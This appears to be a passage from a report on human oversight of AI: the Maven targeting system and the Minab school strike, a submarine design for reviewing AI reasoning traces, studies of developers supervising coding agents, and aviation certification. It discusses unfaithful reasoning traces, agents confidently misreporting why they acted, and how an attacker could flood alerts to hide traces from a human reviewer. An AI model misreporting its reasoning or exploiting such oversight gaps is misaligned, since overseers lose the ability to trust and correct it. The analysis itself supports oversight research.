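Richards and Arrington (2026) make a more careful proposal in *The Machine Staff*. They would cut the part of a headquarters that produces information, such as the officers who combine intelligence reports and keep assessments up to date, and keep most of the part that coordinates and answers for decisions. They accept that a smaller staff may be unable to carry on when a network link fails or a section chief is killed, whereas a large one can because several people know roughly the same things.

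Smaller staffs also make the checking problem worse. At 30 seconds per plan, ten planners can split 300 plans and read them all in 15 minutes, but two planners need 75. A commander who wants fewer people and more options has to trust the software's ranking more. Richards and Arrington want the remaining officers to be more expert, but today's experts presumably learned much of their trade by doing the work that the software would take over. Bainbridge's warning about the next generation of plant operators also applies to future officers.

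Richards and Arrington recommend that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters before adopting it more widely. Such a trial should include days when the network is down and the small staff has to plan by hand.

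## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a software platform that puts intelligence on a shared map, recommends targets and lets users order strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the platform helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day, they hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

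Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to combat units. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The programme's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, called Maven below. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

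### From a sensor to an approved target

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. An image-recognition program draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Maven shows the truck on the same map as radar data, intercepted signals, intelligence reports, friendly forces and the civilian population. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the truck, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a video feed.

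Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the same work used to require eight or nine separate systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. That sounds more like an impression than a measurement, but it fits the experience of the security analysts who spent their shifts copying values between browser tabs.

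A targeting staff can recognize a missile launcher by its appearance, but a barracks and a school can look much alike from above, and a building can change its use without changing its shape. To know what a building is used for, the staff depends largely on a database entry and on whether anyone has checked it since it was written.

### Four parts, and the evidence for each

The AI in Maven has at least four parts that can fail separately, though people often speak of it as one thing. The evidence about these parts varies in quality. CSIS draws on public demonstrations, documents Palantir has not published, and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which quotes named and unnamed officials.

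| Part | What it does | Evidence on the record | Unnamed or unpublished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Hold reports and records about sites and forces | Manson counted 179 data sources in Central Command's version in 2024 | Industry sources say the number has grown a good deal |
| Image recognition | Finds vehicles, people and other objects in pictures | Public demonstrations | An official credits it with a tenfold gain in targeting speed |
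| Workflow software | Shows the map, ranks weapons, passes on orders | Public demonstrations and Stanley's statements | Palantir's documents list its functions |
| Language model | Answers questions, works through documents, suggests courses of action | A former Maven technology chief's description | The same official credits it with a further fivefold gain; Palantir's documents name the tools |

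The language model has so far been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, which was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. Sean Batir, Maven's technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency until 2025, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software and look for patterns over time. According to Palantir's documents, a tool called Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, and another helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

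There is less public evidence about Claude's use in combat. CSIS cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military also used it in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account describes what an operator typed or how Claude responded. In Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield in an imagined scenario and receives proposed plans.

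The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it in Maven.

The unnamed official's speed figures also call for caution. If the tenfold and fivefold gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, while CSIS says the number of targets struck rose tenfold. Both could be true, since the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit. But nobody has published how the official measured speed, or what happened to accuracy.

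CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, replies that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Shabibi is more convincing, because CSIS gives no error rate to support its claim. But the rise in civilian deaths in Shabibi's title does not prove that Maven made targeting worse, since more strikes or looser rules could also cause such a rise.

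Shabibi also describes an early case from 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the men inside. A survivor, who lost an arm, said the men were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the military rejected this claim. If the survivor's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it, which image recognition could not establish.

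### A thousand targets in a day

A tenfold increase in targets is a major change in scale. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. How much attention each target could have received depends on how many people shared the work and when they did it. CSIS gives no staffing figure for the war, but it repeats the comparison between about 20 people using Maven and 2,000 in the Iraq war, which it bases on army exercises in 2023 and 2024.

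The table applies those staff numbers to 1,000 targets. It generously assumes that everyone spends 12 hours a day reviewing targets.

| Who reviews the targets | Time available per target |
|---|---|
| One commander, awake for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 people in one day, each target seen by two people | 7 minutes per person |
| 20 people in one day, each target seen by one person | 14 minutes |
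| 20 people over the preceding 30 days, each target seen by one person | 7 hours |
| 2,000 people in one day, each target seen by one person | 24 hours |

In fourteen minutes, someone can read a file and look at a recent photograph, but probably cannot check whether the file is correct, for example by finding out who has been using the building in the past year. In 86 seconds, a commander can do little more than check that others have done their work.

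The row with 30 days of preparation matters most for the opening day of a war, because buildings don't move and a staff can list them as targets long before the war starts. A school hit on the first morning was probably on such a list. Time pressure on the day may therefore explain less about the Minab strike than about the later strikes on moving targets. Time could still have been short if the staff drew up the list in a hurry or spent the available time on something else.

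Striking more targets also produces more mistakes. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and reviewers never notice. A force that strikes 100 targets a day from those records will hit such a building about once every ten days, and at 1,000 targets a day it will hit about one a day. To keep the number of wrong strikes constant, the staff would have to cut the list's error rate to a tenth while each target gets less attention.

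### The strike on 28 February

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School took place between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning, during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the findings of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which consists of three independent experts. Their investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower storey. Children then went upstairs, where the second munition hit them. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

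YAC News reports that the strike killed at least 156 people, most of them children, while Iranian state media have said 168. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the base. The failure was therefore in the decision to target the building.

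The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

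Other reports point to old intelligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that credible civil society organisations saw failures to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence, as the most likely explanation. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and has a strong motive to pass on such a story, so this is a lead rather than an established fact. If true, it would matter considerably, because it would mean that somebody had the chance to notice that the intelligence was outdated.

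The military also had fewer people assessing the risk to civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risk to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026. According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, partly because of staff cuts.

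A rough calculation shows the effect of such cuts. If a specialist needs ten minutes to compare one target with recent photographs, maps and public websites, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours. Ten specialists working ten-hour days would finish in less than two days, while one would need nearly 17. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News text carried by Global Issues, describes the school as "clearly identifiable", so even a short check might have found it.

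A person seems to have made the final decision. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that the software ordered the attack. In October the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in a wartime video statement carried by Newswav that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". We don't know from these accounts who approved the school as a target, what that person saw on the screen, or how long they looked at it.

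### What the inquiries have settled

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It did not need to find that anyone knew the building was a school. Anzalone reports that the mission concluded the United States had acted recklessly by aiming at the building without proper verification, and called the failure "beyond mere negligence". In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

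The American government's position has shifted but remains unclear. President Trump first blamed Iran, without giving evidence, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, which it is not known to possess. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In mid-September, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Naharnet, 2026).

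The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date for the findings by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a date.

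The published accounts don't establish what part, if any, the language model played. "Maven recommended the site" could describe several events. A conventional program might have pulled every site labelled Revolutionary Guard from a database and sorted the list. An analyst might have asked Claude for military sites near the coast and received the school among the answers. Or Claude might have summarised a file on the base and left out a line about the school. An operator would need a different habit of checking in each case. With a database search, the operator should check how old the record is, and with a summary, also what the original says.

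### Was the approval a formality?

One interpretation of the strike is that human approval had become a formality. The reported overconfidence in Maven's recommendations and the compression of hours of work into minutes both fit this interpretation, as do experiments such as the Lahore trial, in which trained physicians scored much lower when a language model's advice contained planted errors. A commander who receives a list of 1,000 targets that look equally well documented has no obvious reason to check one more closely than the rest. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the commander can only judge whether an entry looks acceptable, and an entry marked "Revolutionary Guard facility" looks like an acceptable target.

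But if the record was wrong, a human analyst compiling the target list by hand from the same database would have included the school too. On this second reading, the failure lay in data and organisation. Somebody failed to update a record, the government had abolished the programme designed to catch such errors, and the specialists who might have looked at the site did not. More time for approval would not have helped if the approver had spent it rereading the same record.

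The evidence for the failure in data and organisation is stronger than the evidence for overconfidence. Several sources report that the intelligence was out of date, and the staff cuts are well documented. The claim about overconfidence comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished review, and some of them may prefer to blame software rather than colleagues, or the reverse.

Still, bad data explains only how the school got on the list, not why nobody removed it during approval, which exists to catch such errors. Any large database contains old entries, so an approval process that works only when every record is current gives little protection. If CNN's report about bypassed warnings is right, the data problem was visible and people went ahead anyway. That would look more like the alert fatigue of security analysts than automation bias in the usual sense, since people would have ignored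 the system's warnings instead of trusting its advice. The resemblance would be stronger if a large share of the records carried the same warning.

The system's logs could settle much of this if they record how long the approver had the school's entry open, whether anyone opened a recent photograph, and how many of the day's recommended targets people rejected. A rejection rate of 10% would suggest that people were really reviewing the targets. If they rejected none of 1,000, either the list was extraordinarily good or nobody was reading it, and the strike on the school makes the first explanation hard to believe.

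### The hearing and the new checks

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI helps to make. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to step in. Their concern extended to systems that leave every decision to a human, as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

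The military's leaders have not been persuaded to slow down. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles," among other things. Retired General Votel told Task & Purpose that AI belongs in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. A 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar supports his point. One analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, so most would go unseen without software. A thorough search of recent images was also needed before the strike on the school in Minab.

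Central Command responded to the strike by adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information about civilian activity and now requires staff to review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

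These changes address the reported cause of the error, and they could do a lot of good with little extra work. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really civilian buildings, and that a checking program catches four of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 995. Analysts then have about 104 flagged targets to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 35 hours, which three people could finish in a 12-hour day. The number of civilian buildings left on the list falls from five to one.

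The benefit depends on people acting on the flags. In this example, about 100 of the 104 flags are false alarms, so an analyst who has cleared 30 in a row will be tempted to clear the next without looking. Commanders who bypassed warnings in February could also bypass these. The one civilian building that the program misses is now harder to find, because the database lists it as a target and the check did not flag it. If the check relies partly on the same old records, passing it adds no evidence that the building is a valid target.

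Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst finds that a "barracks" is a school and removes it from today's list, it could return on next month's list unless someone also changes the record. That person needs the time and authority to do so, which is again a staffing problem. Hudson also points out that no rule requires the military to pause, hold an independent audit and account publicly after a strike that gravely harms civilians. The reports of these changes appeared seven months after the strike, and Hudson's figure of 13,500 strikes dates from well before those reports.

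### From lists to agents

Agents will probably bring the next change for operators. According to Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS, Maven Agent Studio already gives users assistants with access to their organisation's information and tools. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, such an agent received drone detections and suggested what to do next. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy goes further with a project, Agent Network, to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

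The strategy describes what Agent Network is meant to do, but its effect on operators' work is not documented. If it succeeds, the operator's tasks will change again. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a Maven user still selects a detection, compares the weapons and chooses one. With agents, the user might receive a complete package containing the target, the evidence, the weapon and a legal justification, and only have to accept or reject it. Performing fewer of the steps would give the user fewer chances to notice something odd, such as a playground beside the barracks.

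David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. The distinction is useful for writing rules, but it is harder to apply when several AI agents work in sequence and a human gives one approval at the end. Formally, the agents only support the decision, but they have already determined which targets the human sees and which facts come with them. A rule that protects human control would also have to cover those earlier steps, for example by requiring a person to check a building's current use with a source that the agents did not choose.

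## A submarine watchstander who must review AI reasoning

A person can check the earlier steps of an AI system's work only if there is time to read them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) examines this problem for a submarine's fire control technician, a sailor who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. Under the paper's proposal, the sailor would also monitor a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand networked devices, from combat computers to printers. An AI system would investigate anything unusual on the network, and the sailor would have to review its reasoning traces, the step-by-step justifications it writes for conclusions such as "harmless".

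The display lists a rootkit, a hidden program that gives an intruder control of a machine, beside a notice about old printer software. Some alerts need a repair that the crew can't make at sea, and others come with the system as installed and never clear. Sailors learn to ignore such a list, as security analysts do when most of their alerts are false. Conklin and colleagues describe a design but report no trial of it. They used AI to generate the paper's picture of the display because they could not publish a real one.

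### Why the busiest moments can be the most dangerous

The sailor has more work when the submarine is at periscope depth or on the surface, has many vessels around it, manoeuvres often, opens a torpedo tube or defends itself. The worst case that Conklin and colleagues describe is a submarine that is shallow, in a crowded passage and keeping radio silence. If an intruder corrupts the positions of nearby ships at that moment, the crew may have only minutes to avoid a collision and can't call specialists on shore. In open water, the crew might spend an hour restarting computers after the same fault.

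Conklin and colleagues go too far in treating the submarine's connection to shore as a single measure of both load and access to help. Their rules rate deep running as low load, even though a deep submarine can't reach shore. A shallow submarine has a high load but may be able to raise a mast and call shore. High load and isolation occur together mainly when a submarine is shallow and must stay silent.

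They sensibly keep load separate from exposure, the chance that current outside connections let in an attack. During a routine communications window, load is low and exposure is high. When the submarine is evading a torpedo with its links off, load is high and exposure is low. Low exposure is only partly reassuring, since an intruder who got in earlier may not need a live connection to do damage.

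### How the software decides what to show

For each trace, the software estimates the risk that the AI system is wrong. It bases this estimate on the system's stated confidence, signs that the trace may not reflect how the system reached its conclusion, and the trace's length, because long traces tend to come with hard cases and take people longer to review.

The software then estimates how much attention the sailor can spare, using data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels means high load, as do three manoeuvres in the past hour, an open torpedo tube or a torpedo in the water. A training exercise means low load. Laboratory methods can estimate workload with more than 90% accuracy, but they need eye trackers or sensors on the body, which are impractical on a submarine. Conklin and colleagues say their thresholds still need calibration.

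Conklin and colleagues include the number of alerts in the data for estimating capacity, which looks dangerous because they warn elsewhere that an attacker may be able to influence alert volume. An intruder who set off hundreds of trivial alerts could make the software classify the sailor as overloaded and hide more traces.

With both estimates, the software chooses one of four responses:

- handle the trace automatically and keep it in a log
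- ask the sailor to spot-check its riskiest step
- ask the sailor to audit the whole trace
- send it to a cybersecurity team on shore, if the submarine can communicate

As the sailor gets busier, the software handles more of the low-value traces itself. When exposure rises, it shows the sailor more.

### Twenty minutes for sixty traces

Suppose the AI system writes 60 traces an hour and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them all would occupy three sailors full time. A sailor with 20 spare minutes an hour can read six traces in full or spot-check 40 for half a minute each. If every trace has six steps of equal length, the full reads cover 36 of the hour's 360 steps and the spot checks cover 40, so about nine tenths of the reasoning goes unread either way.

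With full audits, the sailor leaves 54 traces unopened and misses every error in them. With spot checks, the sailor leaves only 20 unopened, but also leaves five steps unread in each of the other 40. The table shows how many errors the sailor finds on average if three of the 60 traces each contain one faulty step and the sailor recognises every faulty step they read.

| What the software can identify | Six full audits | 40 spot checks |
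|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it chooses at random | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Risky traces, but not the faulty step | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The faulty step, but not risky traces | 0.3 | 1.3 |

(The middle row assumes that two of the faulty traces rank in the top six and all three in the top 40. The last row assumes that the software highlights the faulty step two times in three.)

Reading one step in six at random takes a sixth of the time and finds a sixth of the errors, so spot checks are more efficient than audits only if the software can identify the steps where it is likely to be wrong. A mixed plan, such as four audits and 16 spot checks, also fits into 20 minutes. With only five minutes to spare, the sailor can do ten spot checks or one audit. Like highlighting in a draft medical note, a spot check can't reveal an omission.

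Three minutes a trace may be optimistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The employees took about five to ten minutes per answer, depending on the display, including time spent thinking aloud. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the questions differed between displays. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. At seven minutes a trace, the sailor could audit fewer than three an hour.

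People review short, plain reasoning traces more accurately. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in traces that averaged about four steps and asked 50 people to find them. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in simple step-by-step traces, but only 52.2% in traces that began with a general template for solving such problems. They located 57.1% in the format they liked best, a plan followed by its execution. They also reported errors in 19.2% of sound traces in that format, compared with 7.7% in the simple format. A navy that chose a format by sailors' preference might therefore choose badly.

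Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces overwhelming and disagreed about which steps to check, even though they had been told to look for errors and had nothing else to do. A sailor on watch would have a harder time. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people examine the reasoning less when they already agree with the conclusion, and omissions are the hardest errors to spot. A sailor who has seen a hundred false alarms will agree with a conclusion of "harmless" before reading the reasoning.

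### How programmers supervise agents

Programmers provide the best evidence of how people supervise AI agents at work because so many of them already do it. Many coding agents stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them.

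Most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Still, the decline is a bad sign for a sailor who makes 40 spot checks an hour and would reach 50 early in the second hour.

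As people gain experience with agents, they require approval less often and interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newcomers let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, each turn being one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction.

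Much of the correction comes after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but objected to the agent's work in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

Few programmers seem to read an AI agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of looking at its thought process. They gave it small tasks and checked the results. This is reasonable for software, because a developer can run the program and see whether it works. The sailor can't test the label "harmless"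 this way, and a mistake may have no visible effect for weeks. The submarine proposal therefore depends on the sailor reading the AI's reasoning, which experienced developers mostly avoid doing.

High stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of AI agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

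In the survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a lower workload but still found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as understanding code they had not written, very or extremely demanding. A navy that measured only total workload might therefore miss that the remaining work had become harder.

One person can supervise only a few agents closely. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who ran several coding agents in parallel, participants used an average of 2.31 agents in one condition and 3.25 in the other. The limit depends on how long an agent can work alone. If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can serve at most five agents, and only if no two need attention at the same time.

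*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models how to share one person's attention among such requests. If agents can do nothing until the person replies, and every reply takes equally long, the person should answer the most important question first. But an agent can also keep looking for the information after asking, and may no longer need the answer. The submarine system could likewise gather more evidence while a doubtful trace waits for the sailor.

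### Whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer

Even a sailor with time to read every trace might not learn why the AI system reached its conclusion. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that traces are frequently unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for the choice. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. A trace may therefore guide the answer in one case but not in another, and both kinds of trace look the same on the watchstander's screen.

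One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and sounded very confident. Others treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) argues that readers misunderstand such texts, so a better model would not necessarily prevent this.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that a technician scheduled a file transfer, the sailor can check the maintenance record, however the model reached its conclusion. Spot checks are more vulnerable to unfaithful traces because they work only if the conclusion depends on the highlighted step. If it depends on something missing from the trace, the sailor may confirm that the step is true and still accept a false conclusion. The sailor therefore needs the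 original log entry beside each step, as with security alerts, and should also ask whether that entry is enough to support the conclusion.

The risk estimate relies partly on the model's confidence, so, like the drones' confirmation system, it can let a confident mistake through.

### Hidden traces and forced samples

Conklin and colleagues worry that their own design will make sailors complacent. If the software hides more traces when a sailor is busy, the sailor may start approving the remaining ones without thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a broader argument, close to Bainbridge's, that overseeing a machine wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

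Conklin and colleagues set two requirements in response. The system must keep every trace it handles automatically for later audit, and it must regularly force the sailor to review a sample of them. The log is worth keeping, but nobody will read all of it. If sailors audit six of the 60 traces each hour, about 1,300 go unread each day at sea, and reading those would take 65 hours.

Forced samples also take up a lot of the sailor's spare time. Two an hour, at three minutes each, use six of the 20 minutes available. If one in 100 automatically handled traces contains an error, the sailor will find one about every 50 hours on watch. The other 99 samples confirm that the software was right, which could make the sailor more complacent. People monitor a system better when its reliability appears to vary, and Conklin and colleagues hope that sampling will have this effect. Random samples with hardly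 any errors won't.

Here too, planted errors would measure how well the sailor reviews the AI's reasoning, and telling the sailor afterwards which ones they missed would provide practice. Planting errors in quiet hours would disrupt the watch little, but it wouldn't show how the sailor performs under load. The navy could test that in a simulator.

### An experiment to test the central claim

Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that data on a submarine's surroundings can predict how well a person reviews AI reasoning. They give measures for testing it, such as the share of errors missed and the time taken, but no experimental design.

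A suitable experiment would put trained fire control technicians through several simulated watches in random order, some quiet and others with crowded waters and frequent manoeuvres. During each watch, the technicians would review equally difficult traces, a few with planted errors, while doing their normal work. Researchers would then check whether the load estimate predicted missed errors better than the model's confidence and the trace's length did on their own. To detect a rise in missed errors from 30% to 45%, they would need about 160 planted errors in each condition, or eight for each of 20 sailors, and somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar.

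The researchers should also separate lack of time from poor reading. A busy sailor will likely read fewer traces, but the study needs to test whether load also makes the sailor worse at judging the traces they do read. Some trials should therefore fix the reading time and vary only the other work.

If the load estimate proved useful, a further experiment could compare the full design with software that ranks traces by risk alone. Both groups would do the same watch duties, and researchers would count the errors that got through, including those in traces the sailor never saw. They should also count mistakes in tracking ships, because a design that catches more intruders by distracting the sailor from a collision would fail. Conklin and colleagues say they would publish a negative result. If the result were negative, the navy could still rank traces by risk without estimating the sailor's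 load.

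## Cockpits and control rooms under safety regulation

The submarine display is still a proposal. In civil aviation and nuclear power, a regulator would want proof that such a system was safe before anyone used it on duty. So although much of the research on automation began in these workplaces, language models are reaching them more slowly than they are reaching hospitals or security centres.

### What certification asks for

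The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained in a 2024 concept paper how a manufacturer should show that an AI system is safe enough for aviation. The manufacturer first states what the system is for and the conditions it will operate in. Engineers then work out what would happen if it failed. The severity of that failure sets an assurance level, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. Finally, they write safety requirements and check that the finished system meets them.

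In conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the design back to a written requirement, such as "sound a warning if the landing gear is up below 500 feet". They can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the training data represent real conditions and that the model also performs well on cases it has not seen. The system must also detect inputs outside the range it was built for. This is fairly simple for a temperature sensor, because an engineer can set limits of, say, 0 and 400 degrees. The sentences a pilot might type have no comparable limits, and EASA warns that detection could be much harder for images and language.

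Because experience is limited, EASA will at first keep AI out of functions at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, where a failure could cause a crash or serious injuries. It sets a stricter limit for AI that learns from unlabelled data. Language models fit poorly into EASA's categories of learning because they are first trained to predict the next word of unlabelled text, and most then go through reinforcement learning, which the 2024 paper left for a later issue.

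Variable output also makes language models harder to test. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of answering a question about icing wrongly each time it is asked. A tester who asks ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing the error (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). The tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions would take about 300,000 runs, and someone would have to grade the answers.

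Developers can turn off a language model's random sampling, which makes its answers more repeatable and testing cheaper. But a model that always answers a question correctly in one wording may still get it wrong when a tired pilot phrases it differently. Variation between wordings is probably the harder problem for certifiers, because nobody can list every wording in advance.

Updates are another obstacle. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that a certified system may not keep learning in service and that new versions must go through a controlled, documented process. An airline would therefore need a frozen version of the model, not one that its vendor can update at any time. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects that AI may offer "made-up solutions" without disclosing this to the user.

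### From assistance to teaming

EASA also classifies AI into levels by how much authority it has. The table applies these levels to an invented example in which a controller tells a crew by radio to switch frequencies.

| Level | Relation to the human | What the software does with the radio call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user | Stores calls for later analysis |
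| 1A | Augments what the human perceives | Displays the call as text |
| 1B | Helps the human choose a decision or action | Suggests the new frequency, which the pilot then sets |
| 2A | Cooperates and can act under full human oversight | Sets the frequency, and the pilot can override it |
| 2B | Collaborates under full human oversight | Shares the radio work with the pilot and adjusts to how busy the pilot is |
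| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as a safeguard | Handles the radio while a person monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Handles the radio alone |

EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" for Level 2, where the software can take actions itself. A language model that finds a checklist for a pilot would be at Level 1A, and one that recommends a diversion airport would be at Level 1B. If it also entered the new route into the flight computer, it would be at Level 2.

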